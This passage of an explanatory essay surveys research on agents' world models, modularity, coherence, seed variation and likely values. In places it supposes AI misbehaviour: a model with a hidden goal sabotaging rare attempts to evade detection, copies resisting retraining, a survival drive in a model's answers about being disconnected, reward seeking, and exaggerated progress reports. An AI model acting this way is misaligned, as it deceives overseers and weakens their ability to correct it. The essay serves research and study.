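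The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's design or training, so it covers evolved and trained agents alike. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Someone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

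|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The calculation relies on goals that force the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose a robot has learned to use a swing door that opens on 70% of pushes. We tell it to push the door ten times, but its first move must be a bet on how often the door will open. It turns left to bet on at most r times and right to bet on more than r, and it succeeds if the bet is correct. The door will open at most six times with a probability of 35%, and at most seven times with a probability of 62%. A perfect robot will therefore turn right when r is six and left when r is seven. It would switch at that point only if the door's true probability of opening were between about 65% and 74%, so we can infer from its choices that the probability lies in that range. With a hundred pushes, the range is only about one percentage point wide.

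For an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate at depth 100, the formula limits the error for a 50% event to about 7.5 percentage points. An agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate at depth 1,000 must have a model about as accurate, because long plans are so sensitive to small errors that even modest success at them requires a lot of knowledge.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, the same 90% agent could be wrong about that chance by nearly five times its true size. A very competent agent can therefore know almost nothing about unusual accidents.

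Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is, so nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices. The theorem therefore does not cover most simple evolved agents. The dirt-collecting robot with twenty numbers takes no instructions and makes no plans, so the theorem gives no reason to think it has a world model.

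Researchers trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. A few strange failures are therefore only weak evidence that an agent doesn't understand its surroundings.

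Real agents often cannot see everything, and many make partly random choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. Agents that randomise still have to learn how their world works, although the model an observer can recover from their choices is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

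The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct its world, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. A table that listed a good action for every combination of history and goal would satisfy the theorem without planning. No real network has room for such a table, which makes planning more plausible, but that argument is separate from the theorem.

The theorem also takes the agent's goals as given. It predicts that competent agents in the same world will share a lot of knowledge, whatever they value. Richens and colleagues note that an observer can fully work out an agent's goals only by knowing how the agent would act in several different environments.

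### When evolution produces modules

A network can organise the same knowledge neatly or scatter it. A network is modular if its connections are dense within clusters and sparse between them. Engineers like modules because they can change one part without breaking the rest. It is less obvious why evolution would produce them, since selection acts on how well an organism performs now, not on how easily its descendants could adapt.

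Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested an old idea that modules are a side effect of saving on wiring. Connections in a brain take material and energy to build and run, and long ones delay signals. They evolved small networks that looked at eight pixels, four on each side, and had to report whether both sides contained certain patterns. In half of the runs, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other half, it also favoured networks with shorter connections, although length counted only a quarter of the time. Each condition had 50 runs, each with a population of 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations.

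| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score (Q), median | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs in which the best network split into left and right halves | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers, median | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side", median | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides", median | 222.5 | 12 |

The last two rows come from networks that had already solved one task perfectly and then had to solve the other. Modular networks adapted faster because they could keep the parts that recognised each pattern and change only how they combined the results.

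Clune and colleagues searched through possible network designs and found both modular and non-modular networks that performed perfectly. Selection for performance alone did not favor the modular ones, and it left many populations with non-modular designs that performed slightly worse. Penalizing long connections moved populations away from those designs. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them did not have the same effect, so the change required selection against long connections, not just a tendency to lose them.

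These networks had at most 23 units and 129 adjustable numbers. The task's two halves were independent, which suited modular networks, but connection costs also increased modularity on a task without that division. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found in later simulations, reported in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, that the same cost makes networks hierarchical as well as modular, and that hierarchy by itself helps them adapt.

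An agent's internal organisation can depend on penalties unrelated to its task. Standard gradient training often includes a mild penalty on large weights, but no extra penalty for connecting distant parts of a network. We therefore have less reason to expect neat modules in a language model than in a brain.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares evolved and trained networks that behave identically. The evolved networks come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the program made mutated offspring. A small network drew each picture by taking the position of each point and returning its colour. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

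The researchers then started with random weights in a network with the same layout and used gradient training to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look the same. Each unit inside such a network also produces a pattern across the whole picture, so the researchers could see how each network built its skull.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to features of the skull such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork that becomes symmetric only in the final layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens the skull's mouth and changing another makes it wink, while changing any single weight in the trained network distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

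Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal representation "fractured" because unconnected parts of the network handle the same idea, such as the shape of one side of a face, and "entangled" because features that should be independent affect one another. They suggest that gradient training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, even in large models that perform well.

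Their evidence for this is the skull and two other pictures, one of a butterfly. They chose successful pictures from a site where most random networks draw shapeless blobs, so the evolved examples may be unusually tidy. They call the setting a toy domain.

The comparison also changes both the search method and its goal. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target and kept what looked interesting. People like symmetry, and the skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th steps, before any of them looked like a face. Later changes built on that symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent had to match a finished picture from the start. In a 2011 experiment, researchers evolved networks with Picbreeder's algorithm but gave them a Picbreeder image as a fixed target. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that they were more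 tangled too. Kumar and colleagues accept that the open-ended search may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradients.

If so, agents evolved towards a fixed score would probably have an internal structure about as messy as that of agents trained by gradient descent. A bias towards simple functions would not prevent this, since both skull networks compute the same function and differ only in how they do it.

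Large models show some signs of the same problem. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add up some pencils, pens and erasers, and it was right all three times. When they asked it to add up the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, it was wrong all three times. GPT-4 got both right. It may have learned a single method of adding, or several that now all work, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

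Studies of networks' inner workings have also found patchworks. A network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello learned to represent the state of the board without being told that there was a board. Later analysis found that it updated this representation with many local rules, each for a particular arrangement of squares, rather than with the general rules of the game. A system can therefore have a kind of world model and still be largely a bundle of habits.

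More training may sometimes make a network's internal workings more orderly. Networks occasionally replace memorised answers with a general method late in training, and Kumar and colleagues think GPT-4's improvement may be an example. They doubt this will help much at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little data.

None of these experiments examined values, but a network's motives could be fractured in the same way as its arithmetic. A model might avoid misleading customers in conversation and still exaggerate in progress reports, because training built a separate mechanism for each. It would then have no general attitude to honesty. If its motives were entangled, developers who corrected one habit might change others without noticing.

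### Which abilities come together

An agent can have several abilities because they share a mechanism or because selection required each of them. A good model of the world helps with almost any task in it, so an agent that has one may be able to do many things it never practised. But an agent that holds its knowledge in separate pieces may do one task well and fail at another that seems nearly identical.

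In his November 2025 essay *The space of minds*, Karpathy attributes the difference between animals and language models to the selection pressures on each. An animal has to keep its body alive in a dangerous world, and natural selection gave it fear, anger and drives for status and reproduction. Social animals also use a lot of brainpower to work out what others think and whom to trust. Curiosity and play help animals explore.

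A language model first learns to imitate human text. In Karpathy's view, reinforcement learning then encourages it to guess what task it is facing and how to score well. Companies also compare versions of a model on many users and keep the ones people return to, which favours flattery. Karpathy says "commercial evolution" shapes language models much more than biological evolution does.

He uses the same idea to explain why language models' abilities are so uneven. An animal has to do many different things, often against rivals, and failing at any of them can kill it. When a language model fails at a task, people usually keep using it for other things. His example is counting the letter r in "strawberry". A model receives words as tokens, which may each contain several letters, so it cannot read the spelling directly. For a long time, its training also gave it little reason to learn to count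 letters.

Kumar and colleagues found a clearer case in April 2025, when they tested the model GPT-4o. They asked it to replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list and leave the others alone, and it succeeded all three times. When they asked it to do the same with the words of a short sentence, it failed all three times, because it also changed the second word, "am", to agree with the new first word. Its habit of writing grammatical sentences apparently interfered with following the instruction. Developers can usually train away such failures once they know about them, and newer models may not make this mistake.

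Karpathy somewhat exaggerates how general animals are. People recognise a friend's face instantly but can hardly multiply two five-digit numbers in their heads, although the multiplication requires far less computation. Human ancestors needed to recognise faces but not to multiply large numbers. Animals seem uniformly capable partly because we judge them on the tasks their ancestors faced. Uneven abilities are more obvious in a language model because we compare it with humans, who have different strengths.

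Karpathy also writes that a language model "deeply craves an upvote", but selection for upvotes does not show that the model wants them. The pressures he lists are better evidence of what a model can do and tends to do than of what it wants.

An agent with uneven abilities may also have uneven agency. It may plan carefully when repairing software, where training rewarded planning, and respond almost by reflex in ordinary conversation. Failure at counting letters is therefore very weak evidence about whether a model could carry out a long plan, and skill at software repair does not show that it pursues goals elsewhere.

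### Measuring coherence

An agent is coherent to the extent that a single consistent set of goals explains its behaviour. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that more capable agents will be more coherent. In 2023, the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that they will be less coherent, an idea he called the hot mess theory of intelligence.

He and others tested the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give a model the same task many times and split its errors into two parts:

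error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose a robot should stop 10 cm from a wall. If it always stops at 14 cm, its squared error is 4² = 16, all of it from bias. If it stops at 6 cm half the time and at 14 cm the other half, its average squared error is still 16, but its average position is correct, so all of the error comes from variance. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

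Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general knowledge questions, software repair, and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Hard questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers checked whether difficulty explained this by splitting each model's attempts at the same question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much more incoherent. But telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

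Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. They were also more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so the remaining errors became more incoherent, although this trend was noisy. Gemma 3, another family of models, had similar results on the hardest general knowledge questions, but Llama 3 did not.

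The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

A survey of 15 people gave a similar result for a much wider range of agents. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked it by coherence. The more intelligent something seemed to one group, the less coherent it seemed to the other. There were few judges, and their rankings mostly reflect how people think about intelligence. People also know more about the conflicting aims of a government than about those of a worm, which may make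 the government seem less coherent.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Part of their reasoning is that very few possible dynamical systems (systems that change from step to step by some rule) optimise a fixed goal. This counting argument has the usual weakness that training does not pick systems at random.

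### What the measure misses

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more reliable, with less bias and less variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, while a larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1. The larger model has a fifth of the total error and half the variance, but its error-incoherence is 50%, compared with 20% for the small model.

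On a single pass-or-fail test, the incoherence measure used for software repair equals the pass rate. If an agent passes 99% of the time, 99% of its error counts as variance. This would be true even if the agent had a fixed goal and sabotaged one attempt in a hundred to avoid being caught, so a high incoherence score cannot rule out a hidden goal. This property of the measure does not explain why incoherence rose with the number of actions, because errors on software repair generally became more common as well.

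A model can also have high bias without having the wrong goal. If it always gives the same wrong date for a battle, it may simply have learned the wrong date. An agent with a clear goal can still show variance, since it may reach that goal by several routes. The researchers mostly chose tasks with known right answers, which avoids some of this difficulty but leaves out open-ended work, where a model has more room to pursue its own aims.

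Some of the variance comes from how people run the models. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and developers can reduce this randomness. If they turned it off and used the same prompt every time, the variance would almost disappear, even though the model's weights would be the same. The example questions in some of the study's prompts also varied, which added to the variance.

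Hägele and colleagues point out that their tasks had no serious flaws in the training objective. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may learn it more consistently, and bias could then dominate. They see this as a reason for more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

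The study still gives good reason to distrust conclusions from a single answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between two options on almost every attempt. They chose this question because its answers were among the most variable, but someone who asked it only once could have reported either a strong survival drive or none at all.

Variance also matters for long plans, because small lapses accumulate. If an agent has a 1% chance of losing track of its goal at each step, it will still be on course after 100 steps only 37% of the time. If it checks its work and catches nine out of ten lapses, this rises to 90%. In the study, averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo its actions, but it can test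 a plan before carrying it out.

Most current language models probably fall between a single planner and a bundle of habits. They can represent a goal and plan for it, but they rely on a mix of methods and sometimes lose track of the goal. Training on long tasks should favour agents that notice and correct their own lapses, because other agents will rarely finish. Developers who want agents to complete longer tasks may therefore unintentionally make them more coherent. An agent that can follow its instructions for longer could also pursue an unintended goal for longer.

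## How much the outcome varies from run to run

The same training may produce different goals on different runs, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for an unintended one. Evolutionary search depends partly on chance, so one search for dirt-collecting robots might produce a robot that steers towards dirt, and the next might produce one that steers towards dark patches. Chance also affects neural networks, because the training program usually picks some of the starting weights at random and shuffles the data. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so researchers can repeat a run with only the seed changed and compare the results.

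A process is convergent when different starting points lead to the same result, and contingent when small early differences lead to different results. Biologists have argued for decades about which is more typical of evolution, and their experiments can guide what we expect from artificial agents.

### Replaying the history of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life* that the history of life is deeply contingent. He imagined replaying it like a tape, perhaps a million times, and doubted that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again". Blount, Lenski and Losos point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) that he described two different experiments, one in which the replay starts from exactly the same conditions and another in which something small is different at the start.

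The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris takes nearly the opposite view in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010). He has collected many cases in which separate lineages evolved the same solution. For example, bacteria and archaea, two groups of microbes, independently evolved a rotating motor that drives a tail. He concludes that few designs work well and that evolution repeatedly produces them.

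In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) objects that Conway Morris gathered his examples of convergence informally, so they cannot show how common it is. Blount also describes Geerat Vermeij's more systematic count of 78 major innovations in the history of life, which found that 55 had evolved more than once and 23 apparently only once. The 23 were much older on average, so evidence of any other origins may have disappeared.

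Similar needs do not always lead to similar bodies. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a kind of lemur, both live on grubs that they dig out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Each lives in its own flask. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh liquid containing a little glucose, where it grows back through six or seven generations. They also freeze a sample every 500 generations, or about 75 days, and can revive it later. Blount and colleagues summarised the results in a 2018 review, after more than 65,000 generations.

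| Trait | Result across the twelve populations |
|---|---|
| Fitness, growth rate and cell size | All increased in every population |
| Genes with helpful mutations | Often the same genes, but rarely the same change within a gene |
| Mutation rate | Much higher in half of the populations |
| Growth on other foods | Varied considerably |
| Ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen | Evolved in one population |

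The liquid contains plenty of citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't absorb it when oxygen is present. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that no population evolved the ability to use it for more than 30,000 generations, although each had undergone billions of mutations. Then bacteria that could use citrate appeared in one flask. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports that they made up 0.5% of the population at generation 31,500 and 19% within another thousand generations, then nearly disappeared before they took over.

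When the flask turned cloudy in January 2003, the researchers suspected contamination and threw the population away. They restarted the population from a frozen sample, and within three weeks the flask was cloudy again.

Only one population had evolved the ability to use citrate. This may have taken a single extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any flask at any time, or it may have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. To find out, the researchers revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If one rare mutation were enough, citrate users should have been equally likely to appear from any starting point.

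Blount and his colleagues restarted the population from 16 points in its history and ran thousands of replays. Citrate users evolved again only from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later. In further tests, Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, which suggests that fewer than about one in 2.8 trillion could have made the change. He also found none among 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Some earlier mutation must therefore have made the ability much easier to evolve.

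The final step was an accidental duplication of a stretch of DNA, which placed a copy of an unused gene for absorbing citrate next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) argues that timing also mattered, because the ability to use citrate could take hold only once competition had eased. It would have helped the original ancestor slightly, but bacteria that were rapidly getting better at using glucose would have outgrown any early citrate users. For a time, the ability was even harmful. By generation 31,000 it was slightly useful again, and fewer rivals were improving quickly enough to eliminate it.

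This kind of history matters because some mutations help only when certain others are present. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that if every mutation had the same effect on fitness whatever came before it, later changes would not depend on earlier ones.

The citrate result also depends on how hard researchers select for the trait. Blount and colleagues mention a later study that obtained new citrate users, but only after prolonged and intense selection for that ability. Changing the selection process can therefore turn a rare accident into a fairly repeatable outcome.

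### Separating adaptation, chance and history

Researchers can measure how much of an outcome comes from adaptation, how much from chance and how much from history. Suppose they take two organisms with different evolutionary pasts, start three populations from each, and put all six in a new environment where their initial fitness is 1.0. The first organism's populations evolve to a fitness of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, and the second's to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Adaptation accounts for the rise of 0.35 in average fitness across all six populations, history for the gap of 0.3 between the two groups' averages, and chance for the differences within each group.

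Michael Travisano and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with Lenski's bacteria. They took one bacterium from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations, started three new populations from each, and fed them maltose, a different sugar, for 1,000 generations. At first the new populations differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but their fitness soon converged. Selection had largely erased the effect of their earlier history on fitness, although in later experiments of this type, traces of that history often remained in the genes.

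Wagenaar and Adami (2004), in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, did the same with digital organisms. The organisms adapted quickly to new environments, but their history still affected how fit they became. History mattered more when the new environment was similar to the old one than when it was very different. In both cases, populations soon lost the ability to perform some computations, as one would expect if the new environment no longer rewarded those computations.

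If trained networks behave like the digital organisms, an agent should keep much of what it learned earlier after a short round of further training on familiar tasks, and less after a long round on very different tasks. This is only an analogy, since the organisms passed on mutations rather than anything they had learned.

Starting points can also limit what evolves much later. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) compared populations descended from different self-copying programs. How the first program copied itself determined which new traits its descendants evolved, probably because some programs could lengthen their code more easily than others. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* (2022) tested 192 populations of bacteria. The researchers took four wild strains, made three more versions of each by adding a known helpful mutation,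 and let three populations of every version evolve in each of four environments. Both the strain and the added mutation affected later fitness, but only the mutation's effect was predictable.

### Values that earn the same score

Traits that strongly affected fitness and could be reached by small, useful steps repeated across these populations. Traits that barely affected fitness tended to vary. Citrate use was an exception. It was very valuable, but some of the steps towards it brought no benefit from citrate. An artificial agent's basic competence should therefore repeat from run to run, but a skill that needs several unrewarded steps may not.

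If several sets of values earn the same score, selection cannot favour one over another, so an agent's final values can differ from run to run. Similarly, the twelve populations of bacteria had nearly the same fitness on glucose, their usual food, and their differences appeared only when researchers fed them something else.

But weak selection does not make every outcome equally likely. Networks favour simple functions, and they may more easily turn concepts they already use into goals. If the probabilities of the possible values are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that two independent runs produce the same values is

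p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If a run is equally likely to produce any of ten sets of values, two runs will produce the same set 10% of the time. If one set has a 90% chance and the other nine share the rest equally, two runs will match about 81% of the time. Ten sets fit the score in both cases, so the number of sets that fit is a poor guide to how much runs will vary.

Even if every run produces the same values, they may not be the intended ones. If moving right is easier to learn than collecting a coin, every run of the video game experiment may produce an agent that moves right. That problem would at least be predictable, so developers could study and correct it.

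### Different runs of the same training

An experiment with language models shows how much a test can miss. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started with the same pretrained weights. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the small part added to give the answer.

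On a standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies chosen at random gave the same answer 93.1% of the time. There were 526 questions, out of 9,815, that every copy got wrong.

The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to detect models that relied on shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that only checks whether the same words appear in both sentences will answer that it does. On questions like this, the copies scored anywhere from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Scores varied much less on most of the other kinds of trick question.

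*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models. They fell into two groups, one that used grammar and one that treated a sentence as little more than a bag of words. The groups occupied separate low-error regions of weight space, so training had apparently found two different solutions. The ordinary test could not distinguish them.

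BERT is far behind current models, and these sentences test grammar rather than values. Larger models trained on more text may also vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared how models trained with different seeds predicted the next token. During training, their predictions first became more alike, then moved sharply apart, then slowly became more alike again. This last step happened faster in larger models and never happened in the smallest. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rarer words and words with more specific content.

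*PolyPythias* (2025) also found that learning was mostly consistent across 50 training runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes, though a few runs were outliers. The largest model had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Researchers have tested larger models mostly by repeating the fine-tuning stage. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to answer in a certain style and checked whether it also gave more stereotyped answers. With three different seeds, stereotyped answers increased by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. The largest effect was more than twice the smallest, and only the largest was statistically distinguishable from zero. If the training had no effect, all three changes would still point the same way a quarter of the time. The result is suggestive at best,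 and a study with only one seed could have reported a misleadingly precise effect.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar problem with measurements of ability. The researchers had been comparing training recipes without checking how much a single recipe's results varied. When they reran one recipe with only the seed changed, the variance between runs was roughly twice the variance from the limited number of test questions, the usual source of error. Small differences between two trained models may therefore be due to the seed rather than the recipe.

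Fine-tuning may only modify tendencies that a model already has. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement. It repeated fine-tuning with three random seeds to separate random variation from lasting patterns, and traced the biases mainly to pretraining. If values behave the same way, models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained network should have similar values.

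None of these experiments measured an agent's final goals, but they show why one successful run is weak evidence about a training method. If 5% of runs produced an agent with dangerous values, a developer who trained ten agents would still get no dangerous ones about 60% of the time, and developers rarely train a very large model ten times.

### Shared representations

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much stronger form of convergence, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A representation is the pattern of numbers a network uses internally to stand for something, such as a picture or a sentence. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis is that models' representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, even if they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. The proposed explanation is that they are all approximating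 the structure of the same world. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of an ideal reality.

To test this, researchers might show two models the same thousand pictures. For each picture, they find the ten others that each model represents most similarly, and count how many appear on both lists. Two unrelated models' lists would share an average of about 0.1 pictures by chance. If two good models share four and two poor ones share two, the good models are more alike in which pictures they represent as similar.

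Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that some of the reported convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Larger models have more layers, so a search for the best-matching pair of layers has more chances to find a high score by luck. The researchers estimated the scores expected by chance and corrected for them. After this correction, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models still agreed more about which items were neighbours, but not about the distances between them, and the trend towards overall similarity mostly disappeared.

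This correction is in dispute. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting the best score across many layers can alone remove a trend, so they consider overall convergence an open question. They also find that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity appear reliably when researchers retrain a model.

Similarity between models may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, using a measure of overall similarity called centred kernel alignment. Networks with random weights scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. The paper attributes much of the similarity to shared design and concludes that training makes models less alike. Random networks may instead score highly because they pass on the structure of their input largely unchanged.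 Under either explanation, a high score does not by itself show that two models have learned the same things. The study also found that representations were most alike on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed, and that this similarity did not extend to how the models turned inputs into answers.

Even if minds converged completely in their representations, they could still have different values. A chess program playing to lose has to track who is ahead just as much as one playing to win, so both could represent every position in the same way.

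The usual measures can miss such a difference entirely. Suppose a network represents outcomes as points on a line, from worst to best. Reversing the line leaves the distances between points unchanged, so a comparison with the original gives a perfect score. That score doesn't show which end an agent steers towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical point that we need to know how a representation works within the whole system before we can treat it as representing anything in particular.

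Richens and colleagues' theorem likewise implies that agents will share knowledge, but not that they will share goals. Language models' measured preferences may also converge, but shared knowledge alone would not explain that.

### Bostrom's three grounds for prediction

If we can't infer an agent's values from its abilities or representations, we need other ways to predict them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) suggests three. One is design, since designers who can reliably give an agent a goal can expect it to pursue that goal. Another is inheritance, because an AI made from a human template may keep that human's motives. The third is convergent means, such as staying in operation, which would help an agent achieve almost any goal.

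If an agent evolved from random weights, we can predict little from its design except how it will behave in situations like those its designers scored, and it has no human template to predict from either. But its environment can provide clues about what it values. Bostrom notes that it would not be surprising if intelligent aliens cared about food, injury or their offspring, since evolution had shaped them. Similarly, a staircase that breaks robots can provide clues about an artificial agent, whichever random seed the program used. Convergent means, which serve many different goals, help us predict an agent's behaviour only if it can plan, and they help more as it gets better at recognising what would be useful to it.

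Language models are easier to predict from what their developers intend, because developers can describe the behaviour they want and train the model to produce it. However, they still can't fully check which goal the model has learned.

We can also predict a mind's motives from what it inherits, though less strongly than in Bostrom's example, a detailed copy of a person's brain. He warned that copying or later improvements could corrupt even that mind's values. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, so it acquires many conflicting motives rather than one person's character, and reinforcement learning then changes which of them affect its behaviour. Learning from human writing probably makes human-like motives more likely than in an agent evolved from random weights, but some of those motives are unwelcome. Bostrom expected simple goals, such as counting grains of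 sand, to be easier to create than human-like values. That is less clear now that models trained on human text can imitate human values without anyone programming them.

Knowing which means are useful for most goals helps less in predicting what a language model will do than what an ideal planner would do, because a model can lose track of its task or give other aims priority.

Copies of a single model are much easier to predict from one another than separately trained models are, because they come from the same training run and have identical weights. They also share any flaws in the model's design. A test of one copy is therefore good evidence about the others, provided it covers the situations they will face. The copies can still behave differently if they receive different instructions, keep different memories or choose their words partly at random.

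Copying also changes which strategies help an agent reach its goals. Bostrom points out that an agent that can make exact duplicates of itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. If a copy cares only about getting a task done, it might accept being switched off as long as another copy could finish the task. It would have more reason to resist retraining that changed the goal in every copy.

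The same uniformity makes mistakes more harmful. If one model in twenty had a dangerous flaw, a company using twenty separately trained models would expect about one to have it. With twenty copies of a single model, there is a 95% chance that none has the flaw and a 5% chance that they all do.

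## What early artificial agents reveal about their values

Researchers disagree about what motivates a language model after reinforcement learning, given that it has already absorbed human motives from text. The model may end up playing a human-like character, wanting high scores, valuing a set of proxies, or pursuing some further goal that obedience happens to serve. Language models now do enough different kinds of work for people to start testing these ideas.

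### A character drawn from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue for the first possibility. To predict how a story continues, a model has to work out what the characters believe and want. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only pretraining ended the story with David writing a lukewarm reference.

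Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many people, fictional characters and machines. Developers then present each request as part of a dialogue between a user and "the Assistant", and train the model to write the Assistant's lines the way they want. According to Marks and colleagues, this later training mostly determines what sort of character the Assistant is, and that character's traits explain most of the behavior users see.

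Some of the evidence that models picture the Assistant as a person comes from times when they spoke as if they were human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see how either remark would have earned a reward in training, but both make sense if the model pictures the Assistant this way.

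Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character is the only source of a model's goals. At one extreme, the network might be an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. People often draw this agent as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the network might resemble an operating system that runs a simulation of the Assistant and has no aims of its own. In one intermediate case, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters wanted it.

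### Scores, proxies and further goals

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) presents the case for expecting agents to want reward. The essay accompanies AI 2027, a scenario about rapid AI progress, and concerns Agent-3, a fictional system that does the work of research engineers. If Agent-3 aims at anything other than reward, it will sometimes receive less reward in training as a result, and training will then push it towards caring about reward.

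This push may be weak, however, because training lasts a limited number of steps and, if the scoring is accurate, following instructions and seeking reward will rarely conflict. Kokotajlo also notes that few humans are obsessed with their own reward system, and that drug addicts may be the closest example.

Proxies could take unexpected forms. An agent that learned to use computers by playing thousands of games might come to want any score on a screen to go up. If its employer later added a score counter to the office chat program, the agent might neglect its work to raise the number. The agent might also value useful means, such as resources or knowledge, for their own sake.

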